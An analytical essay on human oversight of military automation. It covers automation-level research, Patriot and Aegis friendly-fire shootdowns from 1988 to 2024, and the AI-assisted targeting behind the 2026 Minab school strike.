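The most cited attempt to combine the evidence, *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch et al., 2014), analysed 18 experiments together. It ranked each system by its degree of automation, which rises when the machine takes over a later stage of the task or does more within a stage. As the degree rose, people performed better in routine work and had less to do, but they lost situation awareness and performed worse when the automation failed.

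Operators lost the most when the automation went beyond analysing information and began to select the action. The experiments on wrong recommendations point to the same boundary, but wrong recommendations mislead people while the machine is running. The losses described here appear when it stops, because operators whose decisions it had been making have not followed the situation closely enough to make them themselves.

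Whether to accept this trade-off depends on how often the automation fails and how serious a failure is. Suppose, with invented figures, that operators with a highly automated system decide correctly 95 percent of the time when it works and 40 percent when it fails. With a less automated system, the figures are 90 and 70 percent. The highly automated system produces more correct decisions unless the automation fails in more than about one case in seven. But if a wrong decision during a failure does 20 times as much harm as one in routine work, the less automated system is the better choice above a failure rate of about one in 120. The second calculation fits air defence better, because a routine error may waste a missile, while an error during a failure may destroy an airliner.

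Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning tested the trade-off with working operators in a realistic simulation of a nuclear plant's control room and did not find it. In a separate exchange with Kaber, they doubt that such predictions hold in complex work, because complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, not just in degree, and their behaviour is essentially unpredictable. They argue that nobody can deduce how a control-room crew will perform from a student's results with coloured boxes, and that researchers should instead study real work and draw design principles from what they find.

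Kaber, whose experiments helped establish the idea of levels of automation, was also concerned that individual studies showed inconsistent trends. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) defends the trade-off model and argues that simplifying some parts and elaborating others can address some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design.

Both sides may be right about different people. Control-room operators have long training, written procedures, alarms and colleagues, any of which could make up for what they lose by watching. Realistic simulations also tend to involve few crews, so a moderate effect could go undetected. A command post is about as complex as a control room, which supports Jamieson and Skraaning's scepticism about the laboratory results. But a plant follows known physical laws, while an enemy may try to deceive a military crew, and many air defence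 operators have far less experience than nuclear operators. The trade-off is therefore a reasonable working assumption for military crews, particularly new ones, but it has not been firmly established.

### How air defence crews became monitors

*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) describes how this change of role happened in US Army air defence. In the gun era, crews found aircraft by sight and sound and fired at whatever threatened them. In the 1950s, long-range bombers and expensive missiles changed the job to choosing the best unit to fire one or two missiles at each threat. A later command system, Missile Minder, recommended which unit should engage which aircraft and could generate the orders itself. Patriot, which the Army fielded in the early 1980s, moved some of these decisions into the weapon.

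At each step, the operator dealt less with individual aircraft and more with managing the whole defence through a computer. Hawley and colleagues argue that automating the work made this shift unavoidable. They also accept that the speed and complexity of modern air defence require automation, and note that Patriot's automatic mode worked against Iraqi ballistic missiles in both Gulf wars.

Automation leaves a Patriot operator with fewer actions to take from minute to minute but more indications to watch. If the remaining tasks do not fit together, the operator cannot easily form a mental model of how the system turns inputs into results. Crew members also talk to each other less when the machine coordinates the work, so they may be out of practice when they need to sort out a confusing track together. This is a serious loss for revising decisions, because a colleague's objection is one of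 the few sources of doubt that do not come through the software.

Training made matters worse. After Patriot units shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, official boards of inquiry criticised crew training for relying on rote drills instead of judgement. Hawley and colleagues observed that crews learned facts about air defence and which buttons to press, but had little practice in deciding what to do in a particular situation. Crews drilled to give a set response to a cue can respond quickly, but they have not learned to recognise when the cue is misleading.

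Long quiet watches with rare, sudden decisions are the hardest case because they combine all these difficulties. Little happens, so attention drifts. The crew seldom engages anything, so it gets little practice or feedback. When a threat appears, the crew has no time to work out again what is happening. A plant operator who deals with frequent alarms is much better off, since responding to them also teaches the operator how the plant behaves. By Bainbridge's reasoning, a system that almost never needs human intervention may need the most investment in operator training.

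Skill can offset some of this loss. According to research that Hawley and colleagues cite, highly skilled people need less continuous involvement to keep track of a situation and regain their understanding of it faster after an interruption. Automated work does not build that skill, however. Simulators can provide practice, but instructors can only simulate faults that somebody has thought of.

### What Patriot soldiers worry about

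Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, interviewed 29 Patriot soldiers, including operators, trainers and evaluators. The researchers asked them to rank eight problems by how much harm each could do to a mission. A score of 8 marks the most harmful problem and 1 the least:

| Problem | Average score |
|---|---|
| Not fully understanding how the system works | 6.9 |
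| Failing to combine critical information into a picture of the situation | 5.6 |
| Not understanding one's own role in the tactical situation | 5.1 |
| Fixing on one piece of information and ignoring the rest | 4.8 |
| Losing track of what the system is doing and will do next | 4.3 |
| Trouble identifying tracks when information conflicts | 3.8 |
| Accepting the system's recommendations without critical thought | 3.0 |
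| Managing system settings and fire control at the same time | 2.8 |

The top three problems are all failures of knowledge or understanding, while automation bias ranks second to last. This suggests that many soldiers think a lack of ability, more than a lack of will, keeps them from correcting the system.

The ranking is weaker evidence of which problem does more harm, because people who trust a system too much find it hard to notice that they do. The soldiers who worried most about automation bias were warrant officers with specialist technical knowledge of Patriot, and the researchers suggest that knowing the system better may make the danger easier to see. Soldiers also disagreed more about automation bias than about any other problem, with rankings from least harmful to most. The two problems may be linked, since an operator who does not know how the system classifies aircraft has little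 basis for deciding when to doubt it.

The 15 people interviewed as operators also had limited experience, having worked with Patriot for an average of 2.9 years, compared with 13 years for the trainers. Bainbridge's worry about later generations already applies to a crew whose members have never done air defence without a computer.

### Staffs that plan with AI

Most of this evidence concerns people who steer, monitor or shoot. Planning is slower and mostly mental, so applying the results to a command staff takes some guesswork. Still, Bainbridge's idea of working storage seems to fit. An officer who drafts a plan by hand tries several routes and remembers why most of them failed. If the enemy destroys a bridge, that officer may already know that the northern road cannot carry tanks. An officer who picked the plan from a list of ten has to find this out under pressure.

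Clear presentation could also leave operators knowing less. People remember material better when they have had to think about its meaning, so Bainbridge asked whether a display that required no thought would teach operators much about the process behind it. The concern is stronger for a language model's summary of forty intelligence reports, which saves the analyst the effort that would have fixed the details in memory. The tedious data-gathering that Drew Cukor described may also have taught analysts which sources were out of date.

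Bainbridge also argued that if people must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should work by methods and at a speed that they can follow, even if this is less efficient. Otherwise, someone who disagrees with a decision cannot trace where the reasoning went wrong. Two of the tools in the Air Force's second DASH trial generated about 300 solutions per problem, far faster than people can follow.

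Software that takes over routine work can also leave operators more time to think. In one study that Bainbridge describes, pilots with an autopilot reported planning in more depth during aircraft emergencies, apparently because they did not also have to fly. They reported planning in less depth during abnormal conditions outside the aircraft, which the autopilot handled for them. A military staff might benefit in the same way if its commander lets it use the saved time to study the situation. In the Air Force's May 2026 trial, one battle manager's team used that time to take on more assignments instead.

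The long-term effect is hard to judge from these trials because the participants were already experienced. Battle managers who learned their work without AI can recognise a plan as "about 80%" right because they know what a good one looks like, but officers who learn with the software from the start may not develop that knowledge. Hawley and colleagues describe a similar risk in aviation, asking what would happen if airlines taught pilots only to use automatic controls and the controls then failed during a landing.

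A more direct test would have some crews draft a plan themselves and others accept the software's, then switch the software off halfway through the exercise, change the situation, and measure how long each group takes to produce a workable new plan. Repeating the test with the same people after a year of regular software use would help to distinguish temporarily losing track of the situation from losing skill. The published accounts of the DASH trials compare crews with and without software, but they do not describe a crew losing it partway through an operation.

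## Stopping an engagement in air defence: Patriot and Aegis

An air defence crew may have a few minutes, or only seconds, to notice that a label on its screen is wrong. If the crew has already fired, it must also stop a missile in flight. US crews failed to correct the error in time in three episodes. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. In 2003, Patriot batteries in the Iraq war shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from its own carrier group. The jet's two crew members ejected and survived.

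| Aircraft | What the crew thought it was | Evidence against this | Who had the evidence | Time to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Anti-radiation missile | A flight path that was about to change | The battery crew, if it waited | Under 10 seconds or about a minute (accounts differ) |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Ballistic missile | Enough to stop the interceptor, according to an Army board | The officer directing the battalion's fire | The interceptor's flight time |
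| Airliner, 1988 | F-14 fighter | A steady climb and no military IFF reply | Operators in the same room, and a nearby frigate | 3 minutes 40 seconds |
| F/A-18, 2024 | Anti-ship missile | Friendly track symbols and a radio call | The carrier group's staff and the aircrews | About a minute to prevent the second shot |

### The Tornado

On 22 March 2003, the Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions. The crew therefore believed that a missile was heading for their radar. They destroyed the aircraft at a range of 25 km in "perceived self-defence", according to a US Central Command report that FlightGlobal quotes.

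Patriot's software classifies a track by checking it against stored criteria for each type of threat. The UK Ministry of Defence's summary of the official inquiry cites these criteria, which were generic ones for anti-radiation missiles, as a contributing factor. The inquiry board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Broader criteria miss fewer missiles but misclassify more aircraft as missiles.

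A correct IFF reply might still have saved the Tornado. Hansard (2004), the record of the UK Parliament, lists the failure of the aircraft's IFF among the causes. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the equipment had probably lost power, but that it seemed to the two airmen to be working normally. The battery received no friendly reply, and the airmen had no reason to warn anyone by radio.

Accounts differ on how long the crew had to decide whether to engage. The UK summary gives about one minute, and the Central Command report gives less than a minute. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who led the US Army's human-factors review of the 2003 losses, gives less than ten seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). These times may be counted from different moments, but none of the three accounts explains how they were measured.

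The ten-second figure is Hawley's estimate of the time available to decide whether to engage, not to veto an automatic launch. It is unclear whether the battery was in automatic mode. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces both losses to the Army's decision to rely on that mode. But the UK summary discusses what would have happened "if the crew had delayed firing", which suggests that the crew had to approve the shot. If so, there was no automatic launch to veto, and the aircraft would have been spared if the crew had done nothing.

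FlightGlobal reports that the battery was in "autonomous mode" because of its communications suite. This seems to mean that it was operating apart from the wider air defence network, not firing without a person involved. If so, it would have had less help from other units in checking its own picture of the airspace.

According to the UK summary, a delay would probably have led the system to reclassify the Tornado, because its flight path was changing. The crew needed only to wait and look at the same screen again, without doubting the software or finding a second source. That was hardly possible in ten seconds, but a crew with a minute could have used part of it to wait, although waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real.

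Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and this crew was watching up to 50 tracks. The battery had also successfully engaged an Iraqi missile the day before, which presumably made the crew more confident in the system's next classification.

### The F/A-18 and the order to get ready

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before Patriot fired, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode, but it could not launch until someone returned a launcher to ready status. This in effect added a human approval that the system did not otherwise require.

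In April, a battalion's system reported an incoming ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer in charge of engagements at the battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, which he either did not know or had forgotten. The first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready, and its interceptor destroyed the F/A-18.

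The standby procedure failed because the same command prepared the launchers and gave permission to fire. A careful officer would want to prepare the launchers early but give permission as late as possible. Separate commands would have let the director prepare the launchers and still take a second look before permitting them to fire.

Hawley wrote in 2007 that Patriot had misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. In 2017 he wrote instead that there was no ballistic missile and that the track came from electromagnetic interference between radars. The interceptor flew to where the missile should have been, switched on its own seeker and found the F/A-18.

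In the later account, the track on the screen was never the F/A-18, so even a careful check for an IFF reply would have told the crew nothing about the aircraft in danger. The crew needed to find out whether the missile on the screen existed at all. Another radar might have shown this, but according to SpaceNews, the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, found that US forces could not combine data from Patriot's radar and other sensors on the battlefield.

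A Patriot operator can abort an interceptor in flight, so the commitment point came after launch. An Army board of inquiry concluded that the tactical director had enough evidence to abort and recommended a formal reprimand. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted and the conclusion was an obvious case of hindsight bias, in which people who know the outcome overestimate how clear the signs were beforehand.

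Hawley's objection is persuasive, even though the board's evidence is not public. The director did not think he had ordered a launch, so he had to realise that a missile was in the air, and why, before he could reconsider the target. An abort button is of little use until the operator has worked this out.

The Air Force, which controls Patriot's operations, then barred the batteries from engaging anything without its specific permission, even in self-defence. That prevented further mistakes, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to ask permission. In Hawley's view, the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles.

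### What the 18 percent measures

US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the 2003 war. Nine destroyed ballistic missiles and two destroyed friendly aircraft, which gives the often-quoted friendly-fire rate of 18 percent. Because there were only 11 engagements, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for that rate runs from about 2 to 52 percent.

The 18 percent is the share of engagements that hit friendly aircraft, not the share of friendly aircraft that Patriot misclassified. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10,000 friendly flights passed within range and the software wrongly classified two of them as missiles. If crews fired at both and at nine real missiles, two of the 11 engagements would hit friendly aircraft, even though the software had classified 99.98 percent of friendly flights correctly. A system can therefore look almost perfect to its operators and still be dangerous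 whenever it recommends firing. Operators who judge it by its daily record will trust those recommendations too much.

Besides the two shootdowns, Patriot mistakenly tracked another US fighter, which bombed a radar in response, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. This third incident does not count towards the 18 percent because Patriot did not fire.

### Hawley's case against the poorly trained crew

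Hawley argues that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". A crew that knows only its drills accepts every recommendation, so waiting for its approval delays the engagement without adding human judgement.

This argument rests largely on the history of Patriot's automatic mode. Engineers adapted the mode from Safeguard, a US system of the early 1970s for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. A high risk of error was acceptable in Safeguard because its only task was to fight the opening of a nuclear war. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft and ambiguous tracks. Hawley calls its engagement rules "brittle", meaning they do not handle unusual or ambiguous cases reliably. He also found few points at which an operator could influence an automatic engagement.

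When the Army fielded Patriot in the 1980s, it advised crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used that mode against Iraqi Scud missiles with apparent success. The Army came to rely on it while reducing its crews' training and experience. In 1992, Hawley wrote a paper warning about the risks. Twelve years later, a specialist on the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in Iraq.

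Operational tests had already revealed the classification errors, but according to Hawley, the findings did not reach operator training or battle procedures. Developers assumed that operators would compensate for the errors but never tested the assumption. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* reports that the Defense Science Board found the identification problem "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

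The UK summary calls the Tornado's crew "fully trained", which need not contradict Hawley, because a crew can meet an official standard that is too low. The Army's own board said that Patriot was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

Hawley's phrase goes too far in one respect, because a poorly trained crew can still affect what happens, as the tactical director did with his launcher order. But such a crew can't reliably tell a bad recommendation from a good one. Hawley doubts that training can fully solve this, and writes that he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for someone who supervises a nearly autonomous system.

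### USS Vincennes

The crew of the Vincennes mistook Flight 655 for an attacking F-14, even though the data from the ship's Aegis system were correct. On 3 July 1988, the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when the flight took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later, the Vincennes fired two missiles at it.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the official investigation, compared the crew's statements with the data Aegis had recorded. Crew members had reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, but the recordings showed it climbing steadily from take-off, inside a commercial air corridor. It was replying to IFF on Mode III, which both civilian and military aircraft use. The recordings contained no reply from it on Mode II, which is for military aircraft.

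Some later accounts describe almost the opposite. In *Wired for War* (2009), the defence analyst P. W. Singer writes that the Aegis computer displayed the airliner with a symbol that made it look like an F-14, and that the crew trusted the computer over the hard data. In Fogarty's account, the crew identified the aircraft as an F-14, and the hard data were in Aegis. Part of the confusion may arise because, when an operator labels a track as an assumed enemy, everyone else sees the label on the same screen as the radar's measurements. They can easily mistake it for the computer's conclusion.

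The F-14 identification did come from an equipment reading, a Mode II code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. Fogarty thought the operator had left the IFF device set to the range of Bandar Abbas after the airliner had moved away, so it could have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The reading was probably genuine, but the operator attached it to the wrong aircraft.

The altitude error is harder to explain. The large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude, so an operator had to read it from a small numerical display and compare successive values to see whether the aircraft was climbing. Fogarty suggested that crew members under stress had unconsciously fitted the data to the attack they expected, which he called "scenario fulfillment".

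Klein offers another explanation in *Sources of Power* (1998). The airliner's track number changed during the incident, and the system gave the old number to a different aircraft, which was descending far away. Anyone who looked up the old number would have read that aircraft's altitude instead of the airliner's.

If Fogarty is right, people did not accept accurate machine data because it contradicted what they believed. If Klein is right, at least some of them believed the machine data, but the display did not make clear which aircraft the data described. Each explanation can be true of different people in the room. Neither is automation bias in the usual sense, because the computer had not recommended firing.

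Contrary information also came from people. An officer told the captain that the aircraft might be a commercial airliner, and the captain acknowledged the remark. An operator checked an airline timetable but missed the flight, which had left 27 minutes late. The captain of the frigate USS Sides, which was tracking the same aircraft, judged it was not a threat.

According to Fogarty, the captain of the Vincennes had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, and he was directing a gun battle for much of that time. His team reported that the aircraft was descending when it was climbing. Comparing two altitude readings taken a few seconds apart would have exposed the error, so there was time for the check. But he trusted his team, and its reports gave him no reason to ask for that check over any other. One person saying firmly that the aircraft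 was climbing might have helped more than extra time.

Human-factors specialists widely discussed the Vincennes incident, but Hawley found no mention of it when he reviewed two decades of US Army human-factors documents on Patriot.

### USS Gettysburg

The Gettysburg's crew had neither accurate data nor an accurate idea of how bad the data were. The Navy released its investigation in December 2025, with many of its conclusions blacked out. Marine Corps Times gives the fullest timeline of the evening of 21 December 2024:

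| Greenwich time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 5 pm | The carrier USS Harry S. Truman launches strikes against the Houthis in Yemen |
| 6 pm to just after 9 pm | Link 16, the data link between the ships and aircraft, is down |
| Later that evening | The Houthis respond sooner than expected, and strike jets switch to defending the ships |
| 11:25 pm | A lawyer on the carrier group's staff notices friendly "blue tracks" on a supposed anti-ship missile; a voice on the radio calls, "Stop shooting at us" |
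| 11:25–11:26 pm | The Gettysburg fires one missile at each of two returning F/A-18s, hitting the first |
| Until almost 11:30 pm | The group's battle watch captain gives no order to stop |

The Gettysburg was the group's air defence commander, but its crew had not taken part in planning the strikes. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025), members of the watch did not understand when the aircraft would leave or how they would return. As the jets came back, the watch in the combat information centre was changing over. A helicopter was landing on the ship, so the crew had to reduce the ship's radar coverage, and the group's airborne radar aircraft was having trouble with its radar. Observers on the Gettysburg thought every friendly aircraft had already landed.

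The equipment that should have corrected this belief was unreliable. Link 16 had been deteriorating for weeks. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* lists several intermittent IFF faults, including "stale" returns and IFF data that did not match the rest of the ship's air picture. The crew on watch did not know that IFF was failing. The jets appeared as "unknown", and the crew took them for anti-ship missiles.

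An example with invented figures shows how much that ignorance could matter. Suppose that a working IFF system gets a reply from 99 percent of friendly aircraft and never from a missile. A missing reply is then 100 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly aircraft. If the crew had thought there was one chance in 51 that the contact was a missile, a missing reply would raise this to about 67 percent. Now suppose that the system is out of action half the time, but the crew's screen looks the same. A missing reply is then only about twice as likely from a missile, and the chance that the contact is a missile rises only to about 4 percent.

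The investigators nevertheless blamed the captain most. He had low situation awareness and his team could not help him regain it, but the investigators found his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information available to the crew. The Washington Times (2025) reports that "multiple data points" should have identified the aircraft as friendly. By contrast, the Vincennes inquiry had found no culpable conduct by that ship's captain, largely because of what his team had told him.

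People outside the Gettysburg also had evidence that something was wrong, and it reached the carrier group's staff soon after the first missile was launched. According to TWZ, the crew of the second jet saw the first missile explode before they saw the next one launch, so an immediate order to stop firing might have prevented the second shot. Both missiles had been launched by 11:26 pm, so an order during most of the five-minute silence would have come too late to help either jet. But the silence left other aircraft at risk, including a third F/A-18 that the Gettysburg targeted but did not fire on. The press accounts don't explain what stopped that engagement, which may have been the only successful revision of the night.

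The battle watch captain failed to speak up, and TWZ reports that people also ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. Such calls can reach the right ship without reaching the person at the firing controls.

The wording of an order would have mattered too. In US air defence terms, "cease fire" lets missiles already in flight continue, while "hold fire" also calls for destroying them. Someone who had just heard "Stop shooting at us" would have had to decide to speak and also choose the right phrase.

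Nobody has given a clear public explanation of why the second missile missed. The aircrew told investigators that they accelerated with afterburners, saw the missile's motor burn out, and watched it pass one or two plane lengths behind them. The Aviationist puts the miss at 100 feet, which fits, since an F/A-18 of this type is about 60 feet long. But The Washington Times reports that the missile "deactivated before impact". If someone on the Gettysburg had deactivated it, this would be a case of an operator stopping a missile in flight. The aircrew's testimony neither supports that reading nor rules it out, because they could not see what was happening on the ship. The burnt-out motor doesn't show whether the missile was deactivated, since missiles of this kind normally coast for part of their flight.

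Aegis can stop at least one type of missile after launch. In a June 2017 test of the SM-3, which intercepts ballistic missiles, a sailor mistakenly marked the target as friendly and the interceptor destroyed itself, according to the CSIS Missile Defense Project's *Sailor Error Responsible for Failed Intercept Test*. The Gettysburg fired a different missile, the SM-2, so the test does not show what its crew could have done. The test does illustrate a risk of making engagements easy to cancel, since one wrong label ended a correct engagement. In combat, the ballistic missile would have continued towards its target.

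### Bias in the operator

Automation bias fits the Patriot losses best. The Fort Bliss commander who asked for Hawley's review complained of operators' "absolute trust in automation", and Hawley blames the losses partly on excessive reliance on it. But the Army had taught crews to trust the system "without question", so operators who did were following instructions. A warning about bias would have contradicted the rest of their training.

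In the Gettysburg case, investigators found that sailors up and down the chain of command had relied too much on the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025). Automation bias only partly explains the error, because the display marked the jets as unknown. The crew concluded that they were missiles because it expected an attack and mistakenly believed its own aircraft had landed. This resembles the Vincennes case, where a crew under fire also expected an attack and believed it saw one.

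Bias describes what happened in each control room but explains little of it, because people on other ships and in other batteries presumably have the same tendencies, and most have not shot down a friendly aircraft.

### Training and organisation

A better explanation has to account for what the crews did not know. In its summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the Navy's U.S. Fleet Forces Command blames a lack of joint training, of cohesion in the carrier group and of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup means that subordinates keep speaking up when they think a superior is making a mistake. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group, and a tanker shortage had cut a planned ten-day group exercise to two days.

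In *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita of Georgetown University compare the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis, a broadly similar system. The Army relied heavily on Patriot's automation, while the Navy kept people more closely involved in engagement decisions. They conclude that an organisation's habits can make automation bias more or less likely, even when the technology is comparable.

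Two people in a van conducted a Patriot battery's engagements, whereas an Aegis cruiser has a full combat information centre. After 2003, the Army tried out a larger coordination centre for Patriot that Hawley likens to the one on Aegis cruisers. Having more people in the room creates more chances for someone to object, although the objection raised in the Vincennes's full centre did not stop the engagement.

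The Gettysburg fired on its own aircraft the month after the Georgetown comparison appeared. The incident weakens the case for Navy practice but doesn't overturn it. According to a chart in the Navy's investigation, the Houthis had tried to attack its forces more than 200 times since October 2023. Shooting at two friendly jets in a campaign of that size is a much better record than Patriot's two in 11. The two records are only roughly comparable, because Aegis ships did not engage every attack and Patriot's radars had many more friendly aircraft to sort out in Iraq. They still suggest that the Gettysburg was an exception within the Navy, while Patriot's friendly-fire losses followed from how the Army normally ran the system.

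If so, the Gettysburg's unusual circumstances deserve more attention than Navy doctrine in general. The ship had hardly worked with its group and was in its first days back in a combat zone, with a new watch and a failing IFF system.

Organisational explanations can be too easy to apply, however, because after any accident investigators can find a course that was too short or a briefing that somebody missed. Hawley himself accepts that some such accidents are "normal" in the sociologist Charles Perrow's sense, meaning that complex systems will produce them sooner or later through unexpected combinations of failures. He contrasts Patriot units with "high-reliability organisations", such as the crews of nuclear submarines and carrier flight decks, which stay wary even when all seems well. Those organisations show that better practice is possible, but he admits that this wariness is hard to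 maintain.

### Software procurement

In *Machine Failing* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that researchers studying military accidents focus too much on how forces operate their software and too little on how they buy and develop it. His cases include the Vincennes and the Patriot losses. In the traditional approach, officials fix the requirements at the start, a contractor builds to them, and operators try the software only when changes have become slow and expensive. If developers involved operators throughout, they would learn about confusing displays and unreliable functions much earlier.

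The argument works well for the Vincennes. Sailors who used the display regularly could have told its designers that nobody could see at a glance whether an aircraft was climbing. The argument is incomplete for Patriot, because tests had exposed the classification errors years before the war and the Army failed to act on that feedback. Earlier contact between developers and operators helps only if someone has the funding and the incentive to correct the problems it reveals.

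The Gettysburg incident happened too late for Ding to include, but it supports him in one respect. A Navy officer told TWZ that the IFF problem "was not just a cruiser issue" and existed across the fleet. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. This is hard to reconcile with The Aviationist's statement that no mechanical failures contributed, unless "mechanical failures" excludes software.

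A fault across the fleet can't by itself explain why one ship fired, though, because more than 30 US surface warships took part in the fighting around the Red Sea. Something else must have turned a common fault into a shootdown, and the watch's ignorance of the fault is the most obvious candidate. Earlier repairs would have made that ignorance harmless, and telling the incoming watch that IFF was unreliable would have ended it in less than a minute.

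The Army's experience after 2003 is further evidence that software repairs are not enough. In 2006, the Army tested a Patriot update meant to address deficiencies exposed in the Iraq war. Hawley, whose team took part in the evaluation, reports that simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still far too frequent. Even after many known faults had been corrected, new crews faced situations they could not sort out in time. Because the crews had not met their training objectives, the test could not show what the new software would have achieved with good operators.

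## How target lists carry old judgements forward

Analysts often classify buildings long before anyone decides to attack them, so strike planners, unlike an air defence crew, may have years to question a wrong label. But a building can change without anyone updating its database entry, and nothing forces anyone to recheck the entry until a war is close. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, American missiles hit an elementary school in Minab that a US target database still listed as a military site.

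### From first classification to launch

In *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, Lowell cites a former senior defence official to describe how a building reaches a target list. Specialised analysts first designate it as a possible target, often years in advance and under several layers of oversight. Its database entry may then go unreviewed until commanders consider a strike. Planners use Maven to draw up target lists from the database, and can reorder them by measures such as distance or the probability of destruction.

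The blogger dolos, in *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*, suggests how the Minab building probably became a target. Analysts gave the whole naval compound one number in the US catalogue of installations. Planners chose aim points within it, including one on the building that later became the school, and put the target into a contingency plan for a war with Iran. This is informed guesswork, but it would explain how an early judgement about the compound was still applied to a building that was no longer part of it.

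The table follows a target through the whole process. Much of it is inferred from how the databases reportedly work, because the US military has not published what each official saw.

| Step | What the next person receives | What may have dropped out | What it costs to reopen the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| First classification | A label, such as "naval facility", and a location | The analyst's reasons and doubts | A few minutes with a newer image |
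| Database entry | A numbered record | The age of the images, and remarks stored in other systems | Finding the record and correcting it by hand |
| Nomination for a strike | A line on a list | Whatever the list doesn't display | Persuading planners to drop or replace the target |
| Vetting, if it happens | A sign that someone has checked | Which sources the checker used | Hours of an analyst's time, taken from other targets |
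| Approval | A target that staff present as ready | Disagreement among analysts | Delaying a strike that other strikes may depend on |
| Weapon assignment | Coordinates and a launch time | What the building is | Reworking the timetable and the missile's route |
| Launch | A missile in flight | Nearly everything except the aim point | Diverting or aborting it within minutes |

The later someone doubts a target, the more work the doubt disrupts and the less that person is likely to know about the building. An analyst with a recent photograph can easily correct a label, but a destroyer's crew works from coordinates, which don't show whether the building is a school or a barracks.

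Some information is lost between computer systems. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises an investigation by the Los Angeles Times, describes MIDB, a central database from the 1980s that still relies heavily on manual input. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. Its automated replacement is years late, although the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. During the campaign in Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

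Even a small rate of change makes a list of that age risky. If one military building in 500 passed to civilian use each year, about 20 in every 1,000 entries would be wrong after ten years. The true rate is unknown and probably varies a great deal from country to country. If planners sort the list by distance and chance of destruction, and the display leaves out the age of the evidence, the wrong entries will look as sound as the rest.

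### The time available for each target

US forces struck roughly 1,000 targets on the first day in Iran, or one every 86 seconds. If 20 reviewers had worked nonstop for 24 hours, they would have had about 29 minutes for each target. In 12-hour shifts, with ten on duty at a time, they would have had about 14.

The figure of 20 reviewers is an assumption based on the US Army exercises in which about 20 people with Maven matched a cell of more than 2,000. Central Command may have had many more people checking targets in February. The same calculation with 2,000 people gives 48 hours of staff time per target, though most of that larger staff would have been doing other work.

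Half an hour may be enough to compare an old image of a building with a new one, if the new one is already available. It is probably too little time to resolve a real doubt, which could require searching other databases, looking up the address in public sources and asking another agency.

The pace of the first day is a poor guide to how much time there was to review a fixed target like the Minab compound. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the US chooses such targets in advance and that reviewers normally check them again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Twenty-five US Senate Democrats (2026) pointed out in a letter to the Pentagon that the administration had spent weeks planning the war.

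If half of the 1,000 entries were old enough to need a proper check, and each check took four hours, the work would take 2,000 hours, or two and a half working weeks for 20 people. Nobody could do that on the first day of a war, but a staff with several weeks' notice could have done most of it. Commanders could also have struck only the targets that analysts had finished checking. They want to hit so much at once because the people and equipment inside a building may be gone in a week, even though the building will still be there. That is a military preference, and they can weigh it against the risk of error.

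Forces have to find, identify and strike mobile missile launchers within hours, so for these targets the daily pace does limit the checking. At the campaign's average of about 340 targets a day, the same 20 reviewers would have had around 84 minutes for each.

Maven also makes checking the target a larger share of the time it takes to prepare a strike. Albergotti reports that it condenses hours or days of strike planning into minutes. If planning once took five hours and checking took two, checking was less than a third of the total. With planning cut to five minutes, checking becomes 96 percent of the total, so a commander who wants to go even faster can save significant time only by shortening the checks.

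### The school at Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood on the same block as a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, in a building that had once belonged to the base. Satellite images examined by The New York Times (2026) show that a fence separated the two by 2016. Workers removed watchtowers, opened three public entrances, painted a sports field on the asphalt and coloured the walls blue and pink. The school's exact opening date is unclear.

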